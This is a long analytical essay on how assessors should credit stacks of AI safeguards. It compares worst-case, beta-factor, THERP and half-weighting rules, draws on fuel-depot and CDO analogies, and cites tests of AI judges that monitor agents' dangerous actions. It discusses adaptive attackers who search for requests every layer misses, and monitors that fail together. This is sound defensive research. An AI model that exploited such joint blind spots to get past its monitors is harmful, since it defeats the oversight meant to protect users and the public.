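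Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem, because a developer can pay for a good test and still learn little about them. A bound from 299 cases applies to requests like those 299, but not to requests that someone finds by studying the stack and searching for what every layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs of safeguards against attacks aimed at each pair. No pair let through a smaller share of attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone, so the worst-case rule was right to give the second layer no credit. Their strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks of one type and 19% of a second type, even though the second type had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

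An assessor can require developers to include such attacks, but attackers learn from each attempt, so 299 failed attempts by one team are not 299 independent trials. The assessor would have to limit the credit to a stated level of attacker skill and effort. Developers also have a good reason not to publish the evidence, since attackers could use a list of joint misses to see which requests work. Yang withheld the text of the dangerous actions for a similar reason. A developer could show the results to the assessor confidentially, but then outside researchers could not check them.

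The cost of testing is hardest on small developers. A test of 2,995 cases takes about as much work for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million, but permission to deploy is worth far less to the smaller company. If only the large company tests, their stacks get different credit even if they are equally safe. A supplier that sells the same combination of safeguards to many small developers could test it once and share the cost among them. That would not help a developer that combined parts from several suppliers or changed their settings, because nobody would have tested its stack.

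## Partial credit rules and what they assume

A developer that can't afford a joint test can show only its layers' separate miss rates, and the worst-case rule then gives the stack only as much credit as its best layer. In this situation, other fields use a *partial credit rule*, which gives a stack more credit than its best layer but less than it would get if the layers were fully independent. These rules are easy to apply, but each gives some stacks too much credit.

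### The limit on what miss rates can support

Suppose a rule uses only the layers' miss probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, and never understates the true risk.

1. Nested misses are possible whatever the miss probabilities are, and all the layers then miss together with probability min(p₁, …, pₙ).
2. The rule has the same inputs for this stack as for any other stack with these miss probabilities, so it must give them all the same credited risk.
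3. That figure cannot be below min(p₁, …, pₙ), because the rule would then understate the risk of the nested stack.

The worst-case rule gives this minimum, so it gives as much credit as a rule can without ever understating risk. An assessor who credits a lower figure needs evidence that the misses aren't nested, or has to accept that the figure will sometimes be too low.

Some assessors can tolerate risk estimates that are sometimes too low. Suppose an insurer covers 100 pairs of layers, and every layer has a miss rate of 0.10. The misses are independent in 90 of the pairs and nested in the other 10, so the average true risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019. If the insurer assigns every pair a risk of 0.019, its total is right, although it understates the risk of the ten nested pairs by a factor of about five. A regulator worried about a single disaster can't rely on an average. Even the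 insurer needs evidence about dependence to know that about one pair in ten is nested, and that proportion could change once developers know what earns credit.

### The beta factor

The *beta-factor model*, a standard tool of reliability engineering, divides a layer's misses into two groups. Some come from a common cause that makes every layer miss, and the others occur independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the model to AI auditors. If γ is the probability of the common cause and *q* is each layer's miss probability when the common cause is absent, then

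- one layer misses with probability *p* = γ + (1 − γ)*q*
- all *n* layers miss with probability γ + (1 − γ)*q*ⁿ
- the beta factor is β = γ/*p*, the share of a layer's misses that come from the common cause.

If two layers each miss 100 requests in 1,000 and β = 0.1, the common cause makes both miss the same 10 requests. Each layer also misses 90 of the other 990, and about 8 of those misses coincide by chance. The joint miss probability is therefore 0.0182. (A common shorthand, β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)², gives 0.0181.) Adding more layers can remove only the 8 chance coincidences, so the credited risk can't fall below 0.01.

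This floor is an assumption, and data on pairs of layers can't confirm it. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are hard, and each layer independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each layer's miss rate is then 0.10, and two layers miss together at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. For five layers, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.006. An assessor who fitted the beta-factor model to the same single and pair rates would get a floor of 0.047, almost eight times the true rate for five layers. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a correlation between pairs sets an upper limit on γ but doesn't determine its value.

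Engineers can choose β using a scored checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. They score a design on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training, and a better score gives a lower β. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard's expected values for diverse programmable electronics are roughly 0.005 to 0.05. For two layers at 0.10, that range gives a credited risk between 0.0104 and 0.0141, close to the value for full independence.

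An AI assessor could easily copy this checklist format. Developers would know in advance which precautions earned credit, something the owners of nuclear plants often didn't know. But a checklist of precautions doesn't measure how often safeguards fail together, and without that data for AI safeguards, nobody can say whether using a different base model should lower β by a tenth or by half.

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, gives credit without calculating a joint probability. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can split a grade D requirement between two elements that each meet grade B, provided they show that the elements are sufficiently independent. The credit is less demanding development work on each element. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be using two moderately tested filters instead of one that has passed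 the most rigorous tests. This approach doesn't help a developer that has no evidence on dependence, because the developer must first show that the filters are sufficiently independent.

### The THERP levels

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with people. If an operator has just made one mistake, how likely is the next? The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, offers five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five follow one formula:

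P(second task fails, given that the first failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

Here *k* is the second task's failure probability when nothing has gone wrong before it, and *a* is the weight on complete dependence. With two safeguard layers at 0.10 in place of two tasks, the levels give these results:

| Level of dependence | Weight *a* | Second layer's miss rate after a first miss | Credited risk |
|---|---|---|---|
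| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The analyst chooses a level based on how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in place and time. For safeguards, an assessor might assign high dependence to two reviewers who share an office and a queue, and low dependence to a reviewer and a text filter.

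The order of the layers affects the result when their miss rates differ. At high dependence, classifier A (0.05) followed by rule filter B (0.10) gives 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275. In the reverse order, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.525 = 0.0525, which is impossible because the two layers can't miss together more often than A misses alone. An assessor should therefore start with the layer that has the lowest miss rate.

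Yang and Park write that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and that it recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model based on how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions, but Yang and Park say the field still relies on the THERP equations.

Researchers have begun to estimate the weights from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. The eight published weights range from about 0.20 to 1.00, each based on 12 to 16 students. In one experiment, five of 15 students failed the first step and one of those five also failed the second, which gives a weight of 0.20. In another, only one of 16 students failed the first step, and that student also failed the second, which gives a weight of 1.00.

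These estimates are probably too high for typical pairs of tasks. Every example includes at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have a weight of zero. Yang and Park also set *k* to a generic value of 0.001, although between 6% and 33% of students failed the first step in these pairs. The first example's weight would fall from 0.20 to 0.11 if the true *k* for its second step were 0.10. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, but it gives some reason to doubt 1/20 as the low level's default weight, because even the smallest of the eight estimates is four times as large.

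### Half weighting

An assessor with no basis for choosing a level could average the worst case and independence:

credited risk = ½ × min(p₁, …, pₙ) + ½ × (p₁ × … × pₙ).

For two layers with miss rates of 0.10 each, this is 0.055, the same as THERP's high dependence level. The true risk cannot exceed the lowest miss rate, and the credited risk is always at least half that rate, so the rule never understates risk by more than a factor of two. A rule that gave the worst case a weight of one tenth could understate risk by up to a factor of ten.

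A well-known banking rule uses the same weight. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets some banks use their own models to calculate capital for market risk. For the main part of the requirement, the bank averages two estimates of its potential loss. The first lets gains in one risk class, such as interest rates, offset losses in another, such as share prices. The second adds up separate estimates for each class, as if the worst outcomes happened together. If the first estimate is 140 and the second is 200, the average is 170, so the bank gets credit for half of the apparent 60-unit reduction from diversification.

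The comparison is imperfect because the two rules use different evidence. The bank's figure of 140 comes from data on how markets have moved together, and the Basel rule discounts it because the model may be wrong. Half weighting for safeguards would give half credit to an assumption of independence, without any joint data. A closer equivalent would average the worst case with the joint miss rate from a small test.

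### Comparing marginal credit

The rules give increasingly different results as layers are added. In this table, every layer has a miss rate of 0.10, and the THERP rows account for dependence only between each layer and the one before it.

| Rule | Credited risk, two layers | Marginal credit of the second | Credited risk, five layers | Marginal credit of the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
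| THERP, low | 0.0145 | 0.0855 | 0.00004 | 0.00026 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.1 | 0.0182 | 0.0818 | 0.01001 | 0.00006 |
| THERP, moderate | 0.0229 | 0.0771 | 0.00027 | 0.00092 |
| THERP, high | 0.0550 | 0.0450 | 0.00915 | 0.00749 |
| Half weighting | 0.0550 | 0.0450 | 0.05001 | 0.00005 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.10000 | 0 |

THERP's high level and half weighting give the same risk for two layers, but for five layers THERP's figure is less than a fifth of the half-weighting figure. At that level, each new layer cuts THERP's credited risk by 45%, however many came before it. If all five layers miss the same cases, the true risk is 0.10. Half weighting understates that by a factor of two, the beta factor by ten, THERP's high level by eleven and its moderate level by more than 300. Analysts of human error know that multiplying many probabilities can give too low a figure, and some set a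 minimum for the joint probability of several mistakes. An assessor who adapted THERP to safeguards would need a similar minimum.

The rules also require different evidence. Half weighting needs only the separate miss rates. THERP also needs someone to judge the level of dependence, and changing that judgment from high to moderate cuts the credited risk of five layers by a factor of more than 30, so a developer has an interest in arguing for the lower level. The beta factor needs a value for β. In large stacks, the credited risk is almost proportional to β, because doubling β doubles the floor.

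### Do partial rules fix the incentive?

Partial credit answers the incentive objection only if it changes what developers build. The developer in the earlier example can either lower A's miss rate from 0.05 to 0.04 or add layer D, which has an overall miss rate of 0.10 but stops most of what gets past A, B and C. The beta-factor calculation here sets γ to one tenth of the stack's lowest miss rate.

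| Rule | Credit for improving A | Credit for adding D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Half weighting | 0.0051 | 0.0005 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |
| THERP, high | 0.0033 | 0.0074 |
| Independence | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| *True fall in risk* | *0.0100* | *0.0400* |

Half weighting gives D some credit but still rewards improving A, the less useful project, about ten times as much. The beta factor also favours improving A, by a smaller margin. Under both rules, the credited risk can't fall below a floor set by the best layer, so once a stack is near that floor, only improving the best layer or adding a better one helps much. THERP's high level favours D because it has no floor. But THERP and every other partial rule here would give the same credit to a layer that had D's miss rate and stopped nothing new, because they don't take D's overlap with the other layers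 as an input.

A pass mark leads to a similar conflict. With a mark of 0.01, the stack of A, B and C fails under half weighting, where its credited risk is 0.0255, and at THERP's high level, where it is 0.0165. Adding layers would not make it pass under half weighting unless some layer had a miss rate below 0.02. The stack passes under the beta factor (0.0058) and at THERP's moderate level (0.0036), but if the misses are nested, as in the example, its true risk is 0.05, five times the mark. Partial rules therefore work better for premiums or fines that rise gradually with credited risk than for a single decision to permit deployment.

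### Where AI proposals get their parameters

*SAGE* includes a common-cause term in its bound on joint misses. If a shared failure occurs with probability at most γ, and the layers otherwise miss independently with probabilities of at most ε₁ to εₙ, then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × … × εₙ.

With γ = 0.01 and two layers at 0.10, the bound is 0.0199, slightly above the beta-factor result because the 0.10 here excludes misses caused by the shared failure.

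*SAGE* uses this bound to derive a diversity requirement. To certify a joint miss probability below 0.01, the developer must first show that γ is no higher than 0.01. If γ is 0.02, improving individual layers can't help, and the developer has to remove whatever the layers share. If γ is 0.005, the product of the other terms must be no more than about 0.005, so two layers that each have a miss probability of 0.10 are not enough, but three are.

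The difficulty is finding γ. *SAGE* treats it as an input that developers should estimate from red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system, and from exercises that look for declining performance. It gives no value, and its experiment could not supply one because it compared ten language models individually rather than as layers. Measuring γ may also make the formula unnecessary. Showing with 95% confidence that γ is below 0.005 by testing the whole stack takes 598 cases without a joint miss, and the same test shows directly that the joint miss probability is below 0.005. The formula saves work only if the assessor can reuse one stack's γ for similar stacks.

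Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an AI auditor by what it shares with the system it audits, and assign a β value to each grade. The last column shows the result of applying their values to two safeguard layers that each have a miss rate of 0.10.

| Shared components | β | Basis for the value | Credited risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompts and tools | 0.90 | Assumed | 0.090 |
| Different model version, with some shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | Assumed | 0.071 |
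| Different model family, vendor and tools | 0.46 | Inferred from a panel of AI judges | 0.049 |
| No shared component that learned from data | 0.05 | Top of the IEC 61508 range | 0.014 |

This scheme addresses the incentive problem better than a single β for every stack because it gives developers credit for changing what their layers share. A developer with two layers in the first row can cut its credited risk by 0.041 if it moves to the third row, but by only about 0.0001 if it adds similar layers, however many it adds. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cap the grade of any company that won't disclose its model's origins, so such a company couldn't get a β below 0.70.

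Little evidence supports these values. The 0.46 is derived from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly as much information as two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander convert this to a correlation of 0.44 and then, for a miss rate of 0.10, to β = 0.46. They caution that the judges were rating generated text rather than auditing, that they have not rechecked how the study reached its figure, and that 0.46 is the highest β consistent with that figure. The 0.05 relies on the standard's range, which describes electronics. Although a text filter and a language model share no learned component, their misses overlapped considerably in the earlier test on unfamiliar code.

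*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) considers a care robot whose three layers must all work, with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Those rates alone guarantee joint success only 77% of the time. The paper then supposes that each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time because they share a language model, which raises the figure to 83%, or 82.6% after allowing for cases where all three fail. Dependence helps here because any single failure is enough to stop the robot from succeeding, so failures that overlap spoil fewer runs. All the numbers are illustrative, and 2% is between 2.5 and 5 times the rate at which independent layers would fail together.

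*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which several AI validators vote on an action. The scheme selects the voters using measured correlations between validators' mistakes in each subject area. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) represents shared causes explicitly in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. This avoids reducing every kind of dependence to one number, but someone must still estimate each link. The paper uses estimates from human experts and a language model.

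*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has no term for dependence. In its example, a model refuses 60% of direct attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. The book multiplies the three miss rates to get 6% overall. It warns that layers fail together when they share a model family or a language they can't read, and that an attacker can breach the boundary between two models meant to be separate, but it doesn't adjust the calculation for these risks. Half weighting would give 18%, and the worst-case rule would give 30%.

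### The rules against measured misses

The Claude judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* offer a small check on these formulas. One judge missed 59 dangerous actions, and a second judge with the same miss rate also missed 29 of them. That gives a THERP weight of 0.43, between moderate and high. The high level predicts about 33 joint misses and the moderate level about 14, so an assessor who chose moderate would have underestimated the pair's measured risk by more than half. Even high might not be cautious enough, because the upper confidence limit on the second judge's misses corresponds to a weight of about 0.55. On the same data, the rules and the first judge would be rated at zero dependence.

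A third Claude judge stopped only 3 of the 29 actions that got past the first two, which puts its weight at about 0.88. Applying the high level again would predict 19 joint misses among the three judges, but there were 26. The high level was therefore slightly too strict for the second layer but too generous for the third. The beta factor, fitted to the first two judges, comes closer, with a floor of 27 joint misses. The fitted β is 0.46, which happens to match Ghanem and Al-Bander's value for different vendors.

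The floor didn't apply to a judge from another company. GPT-5.5 blocked 13 of the 26 actions that all three Claude judges had missed, and referred another 8 to a human. An assessor who treated 27 as the floor for every further layer would have given GPT-5.5 almost no credit. A common-cause term estimated from one set of layers applies only to layers that share the cause, and the assessor may not know which layers those are until someone has tested them together.

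## The danger of rewarding layers that fail together

If a rule bases credit only on each layer's own miss rate, a developer can get credit for a layer that stops nothing the other layers miss. The incentive objection assumes that credit rewards added protection, but such a rule doesn't guarantee that.

### The duplicate test

A developer has a classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests. The developer installs a copy on a second server, sends every request to both and claims to have two layers. The copies always give the same verdict, so the true risk that a harmful request gets through is still 10%.

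An assessor can try any crediting rule on this stack before adopting it. Assuming independence gives a credited risk of 0.01, a tenth of the true risk. A beta factor fixed at 0.1 gives 0.018, and half weighting gives 0.055. Only the worst-case rule gives the true risk of 0.10.

A near copy of a layer is harder to spot in the configuration than an exact copy. Two classifiers might use the same base model with different prompts, or a supplier might train its classifier on another classifier's verdicts. The layers would have different names and code, and perhaps different owners, but could still miss nearly the same requests.

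Copies are also cheap. Suppose the developer could instead hire a human reviewer who misses 10% of harmful requests, independently of the classifier. A rule based on separate miss rates gives the reviewer and the copy the same credit, so the developer has an incentive to choose the copy. It could even replace a reviewer it already has with a copy. The true risk would then rise from 0.01 to 0.10, but an assessor who assumes independence would still put it at 0.01. The worst-case rule wouldn't prevent the replacement either, because its figure is 0.10 before and after, but that figure would be correct once the reviewer was gone.

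### When false credit raises true risk

Mistaken credit raises true risk only when the developer uses it to justify a change, such as serving more people, giving an agent riskier tools or removing another safeguard.

Suppose the assessor lets a product grow until it expects one harmful attempt to succeed each year. The number of attempts it permits each year is then 1 divided by the credited risk per attempt.

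| Rule | Credited risk | Attempts permitted a year | Expected successes if the layers are duplicates | Expected successes if they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.010 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.1 | 0.018 | 55 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Half weighting | 0.055 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

With only one classifier, the developer could have accepted just 10 attempts a year, with one expected success. Under the independence rule, adding a nearly free copy raises the expected harm tenfold.

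The last column shows the opposite mistake. If the layers are independent, the worst-case rule holds the product to 10 attempts when it could handle 100 within the same limit. The public loses the ordinary use that would have come with the other 90.

### Comparing the two errors

To compare these losses, suppose that the ordinary use accompanying each harmful attempt is worth 1 unit to society, and that each success does *H* units of harm. The assessor thinks there is a probability *d* that the layers are duplicates, and that otherwise they are independent. Letting the product grow from 10 attempts to 100 is then worthwhile if

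*H* × (0.01 + 0.09*d*) < 1.

If *H* is below 10, growth is worthwhile even if the layers are certainly duplicates, so denying credit is the worse mistake. If *H* is above 100, growth does more harm than good even if the layers are independent. Between those values, the answer depends on *d*, the chance that the layers are duplicates. The assessor can tolerate a 44% chance at *H* = 20, but only 11% at *H* = 50. These limits are based on average outcomes, and an assessor worried about an irreversible disaster would want a wider margin.

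The comparison changes when the amount of use doesn't depend on credit. Suppose a product is already on the market and will face 100 attempts a year whatever the assessor decides. If the developer leaves out an independent second layer because it earns no credit, 10 attempts succeed instead of 1. The nine extra successes equal the number the copy caused under the independence rule.

Giving false credit does more damage when use of the product grows with credit and each successful attack is very harmful. Denying deserved credit is worse when the product will operate anyway and the developer won't pay for a diverse layer without a reward.

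The errors also differ in how likely anyone is to correct them. A developer that has been refused credit for a good layer knows it and can come back with evidence, but one with too much credit gains from the mistake, and the people endangered by it don't know about it. False credit is therefore likely to last longer, which is a reason to start from a cautious figure and let developers improve it with evidence.

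### Independent layers at fuel depots

Chemical plants and fuel depots have credited independent layers for decades, using *layer-of-protection analysis*. The analyst estimates how often a fault could cause an accident, multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each protection layer, and compares the result with a target. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives the example of a depot that fills tanks 50 times a year and connects the wrong tank once in 200 fills. Without protection, that fault could cause an overfill once in four years. An alarm that fails one time in ten cuts this to once in 40 years, and adding a second, independent layer with the same failure rate cuts it to once in 400 years.

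The method allows the multiplication only if the layers are independent of each other and of the original fault. For example, if the tank gauge sticks, an alarm that relies on it fails too, so the alarm gets no credit against that fault.

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overfilled for about 26 minutes before the vapour cloud exploded. Depot operators later sent layer-of-protection analyses of their own tanks to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's laboratory received a sample of 15, examined seven in detail and reported data from all of them in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009). The review found that many analyses did not show that their layers were independent. Often two layers relied on the same level sensor or programmable controller.

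In five of the seven detailed reviews, layers shared a controller, an operator or other components. For four of those sites, the table shows the results calculated from the claimed figures, both with full credit for every layer and under the worst-case rule.

| Site | Claimed failure probabilities | Full credit | Worst-case rule | What the layers shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.079, 0.025 | 0.0019 | 0.025 | Controller |
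| C | 0.10, 0.03 | 0.0030 | 0.03 | Controller |
| E | 0.10, 0.085 | 0.0085 | 0.085 | Operator answering both alarms |
| G | 0.40, 0.30, 0.42 | 0.050 | 0.30 | Several components |

Full credit gives figures 6 to 13 times lower than the worst-case rule does. For site E, Chambers and colleagues concluded that the analyst should discount one of the two layers, which is nearly what the worst-case rule does. Site B's study called its layers "independent" although both alarms ran through one controller. Some individual figures were also too generous, because the relevant standard allows no claim below 0.1 for an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard's requirements.

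The studies also wrongly assumed independence at an earlier step, before they credited any protection layers. Site D's study estimated how often a ship would arrive with too much fuel without anyone noticing. It multiplied several small error probabilities to get about once in 300 million years for a given tank. Two of the checks in that calculation, and one of the protection layers credited afterwards, appeared to rely on the same gauge.

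There is less evidence that operators used this credit to avoid adding protection. Three of the 15 studies claimed that existing systems already met the target, but 11 recommended a new or better overfill protection system. Site D's consultant recommended a more reliable system than the calculation required. Chambers and colleagues approved of these recommendations, given the problems with the studies. They also found some figures that were too cautious, and they worked from the documents without inspecting the sites. Their review shows that analysts claimed independence they hadn't demonstrated, but it doesn't show that any depot became more dangerous as a result.

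Industry and the regulator published guidance in December 2009, and regulators then requested new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks covered by the programme. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, described the recurring faults but did not report how many studies had them. Supporting evidence had improved in some studies, but analysts still handled dependence inconsistently. Some credited an alarm as protection against failure of the gauge that operated it.

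One study estimated how often two operators checking the level in a tank would both make an error. It gave each a one in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that colleagues at the same site are likely to depend on each other, and cited guidance that a second check sometimes adds nothing to the first. Even THERP's low level of dependence would give a joint rate of about 51 in a million. Chambers and Pearson also doubted the one in 1,000 figure, which came from a generic table of unknown origin.

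The two reviews share a lead author, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem, but they still offer a useful warning for AI. Layer-of-protection analysis credits only independent layers, yet analysts claimed credit for layers that obviously shared a part or a person. AI safeguards could instead share training data, which would be much harder to see than a shared valve.

### Diversity scores for pooled debt

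In finance, apparent diversity was once directly worth money. Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled bonds and loans into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on them in slices called *tranches*. The safest tranche lost money only after defaults had wiped out the tranches below it, so its rating depended on how likely many defaults were to happen together.

The rating agency Moody's summarised a pool of bonds with a *diversity score*, the number of independent bonds it treated as equivalent to the pool. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* similarly counts equivalent independent layers, but it uses observed joint failures, whereas Moody's used assumptions about industries. Spreading the same number of bonds over more industries raised the score. A higher score could let an issuer sell more of the pool as top-rated debt, which fetched a better price.

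Suppose each bond has a 10% chance of default and the top tranche loses money if at least 40% of the pool defaults. With a score of 5, the tranche loses money if two or more of five independent bonds default, which has a probability of 8.1%. With a score of 10, four or more of ten must default, and the probability is 1.3%. But if all the bonds default together, the probability is 10% whatever the score. As with duplicate safeguards, assuming more independent parts lowers the calculated risk but not the true risk.

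A recession can hit every industry at once. Rating models made too little allowance for this, and issuers used those models to design many similar, highly leveraged deals, so the same mistake affected all of them.

According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?* by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, investors also paid a premium for CDOs with two ratings. Yet top-rated tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Paying more for two ratings therefore didn't reliably get investors safer debt, though the second rating may still have been useful, because issuers of riskier deals may have been more likely to seek one.

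### How earned credit goes out of date

In the cases discussed so far, the credit was false from the start. A developer can also earn credit honestly, by testing the layers together, and lose the protection later.

The simplest way to make layers fail together is to move them to one base model. Suppose two classifiers on different models each miss 10% of harmful requests, and a joint test shows that 1% get past both. To save money, the developer moves both to the cheaper model. Each classifier still misses 10%, so testing them separately doesn't reveal the change. If they now fail together as often as the paired agents that shared a model, where both failed in 90% of the cases in which either did, about 9.5% of harmful requests would get past both. This is only a rough estimate, but the true risk could rise more than ninefold without any change in the recorded miss rates.

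A provider can also substitute another model without the developer's knowledge, as happened with one of the judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the specialised collection, but only 32% of those in the collection used for tuning. A developer that checked a few routine requests could easily have missed them.

Another judge in the study performed much worse in its newer version, which missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while an older version missed 21. Combined with the text-matching rules, the newer version missed 10 actions and the older one missed one or two. Credit based on the older version would therefore understate the newer pair's measured risk by a factor of at least five. The tests also differed in how the judge received its tasks, but according to the study, the version accounts for most of the difference in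 the judge's own misses. The pattern of overlap was more stable than the miss rates. In every comparison of versions, the rules were much closer to independent of the judges than the judges were of one another.

An assessor who multiplies miss rates can overestimate the benefit of improving one layer. In the specialised collection, the extra pack of cloud rules caught only actions that all four main judges already caught, so it did not reduce the misses that the rules shared with any judge. Multiplying would still have lowered the credited risk of the rules and any one judge by 37%, because the rules missed fewer actions. Their remaining misses overlapped more with the judges' misses than before.

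Attackers can make credit out of date while the stack stays the same. Suppose two layers jointly miss 1% of typical harmful requests, and attackers find a few that get past both. If 5% of all attempts reuse those requests, the true risk becomes

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

almost six times the credited figure. If the share reaches 10%, the true risk is 0.109. That exceeds even the 0.10 that the worst-case rule would have given from the original tests, because the attackers have also raised each layer's own miss rate. The worst-case rule protects against unknown overlap, but not against old data.

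### Checking for shared components

An assessor can begin by listing what the layers have in common, such as base models, training data, written policies, hosting and reviewers. HSE applies a strict version of this check to human operators. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists three situations in which the regulator refuses credit for an operator as an independent layer:

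- the operator stops the process with equipment that belongs to another layer
- the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor
- the operator has other demands on their time.

A human reviewer of AI actions could fail all three conditions. The reviewer might block actions through the same software as the classifier, see only the cases the classifier flags, and have hundreds of other cases waiting.

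This check takes little effort and would catch the copied classifier immediately. But refusing all credit whenever layers share something can be too harsh. Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time for independent reasons, and both also fail if a shared server does. If the server fails once in 1,000 requests, the joint failure rate is about 1.1%. If it fails once in 20, the rate is about 6%. Under the process industry's standard, a shared component can be acceptable if it rarely fails compared with the rest of the layers. Chambers and Pearson warn that this could be hard to demonstrate, especially when design faults count as well as worn-out parts.

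The check can also be too lenient. A list of components can't show whether two separately trained models fail on the same requests, and the judges from different vendors missed many of the same actions. The developer also may not know how a supplier trained its model. Shared duties are easier to see among people, yet Chambers still calls demonstrating their independence "problematic", and HSE uses its own human-factors specialists to judge it. A list that shows no shared components is therefore a good reason to run a joint test, but it can't replace the test.

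### Credit that expires

The assessor could also let credit lapse after a fixed period, returning the stack to the worst-case figure unless the developer passes a new joint test. This would limit the damage from unnoticed changes.

Suppose a stack faces 100 harmful attempts a year, and an unnoticed change turns two independent layers into duplicates with a joint miss rate of 0.10. If the change is equally likely at any time and the next test will reveal it, false credit lasts six months on average when credit expires annually. During that time about 5 attempts succeed, instead of the 0.5 expected if the layers were still independent. With quarterly expiry, false credit lasts six weeks on average and about 1.25 attempts succeed.

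More frequent testing also makes good stacks more likely to lose credit. A stack with a true joint miss rate of 0.001 usually passes a 299-case test that permits no misses, but it has a 30% chance of passing all four tests in a year, so it would probably lose its credit at some point. A 628-case test that permits two misses raises the chance of four passes to about 90%, but requires more than 2,500 cases a year.

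Credit that expires quickly also does less to encourage diverse layers. The developer that bears a loss of 0.2 per successful attack needed credit worth more than 0.9 to pay for a new layer and one joint test. If the other figures are annual, four tests a year at 0.5 each raise that to 2.4. The assessor has to weigh the extra months of false credit under a longer period against the layers that developers won't build under a shorter one. Credit for a layer of fixed rules that the developer controls could reasonably last longer than credit for a model that an outside provider updates without notice.

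### Retesting after changes

Credit that lasts for a fixed period expires on the same date whether or not the stack has changed. An assessor could instead cancel credit when the stack changes, as R-BED does. The triggers could include a new base model, prompt, policy or set of rules. The developer would then test a stack it updates every week more often than one that rarely changes.

This works only if the developer knows about the change. The developer should request a specific model version, record the version that answers each request, and suspend the credit when the two differ. A general name is not enough, because the developer's configuration would look unchanged if the provider pointed that name at another model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, all 1,638 requests to "deepseek-chat" went to deepseek-v4-flash.

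A judge's results can also change when its model version stays the same. Two collections of verdicts, both recorded as coming from the same version of one Claude judge, contained 48 and 72 misses among the 560 dangerous actions. With another judge, false alarms on 379 harmless actions went from 6 to 76. The collections differed in their instructions and in how the judge received its tasks. A developer that changes only the software around a model may therefore need a new test.

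Each new test also needs fresh cases. If a developer repairs its stack after every joint miss and then repeats the same cases, a clean result shows only that the repairs work on those cases. The assessor could keep a private collection and draw a different sample each time, but realistic harmful cases are expensive to write, and frequent testing would use them up faster.

Retesting only when the stack changes misses changes in attackers' behaviour, so the assessor also needs reports of real attacks to trigger new tests. Attacks that get past every layer matter most, but they are the least likely to be reported. They trigger no alerts, whereas an attack that gets past one layer may trigger an alert from another. The developer may learn of them only when someone reports the harm.

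## Requiring layers without crediting them

A regulator could also require developers to add certain layers whether or not they receive credit for them. The assessor could keep using the worst-case rule to decide what to permit, and developers would still build a diverse layer that earned no marginal credit.

### The British duty

British health and safety law imposes a general duty of this kind. Firms must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's test, under which the owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A firm must therefore adopt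 some measures even when the burden outweighs the reduction in risk.

How much more is a matter of judgement. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE notes that the courts have not settled what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and offers no formula of its own. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear directorate started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, a factor of 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. With a factor of 2, a firm must adopt a measure that costs up to twice its benefit.

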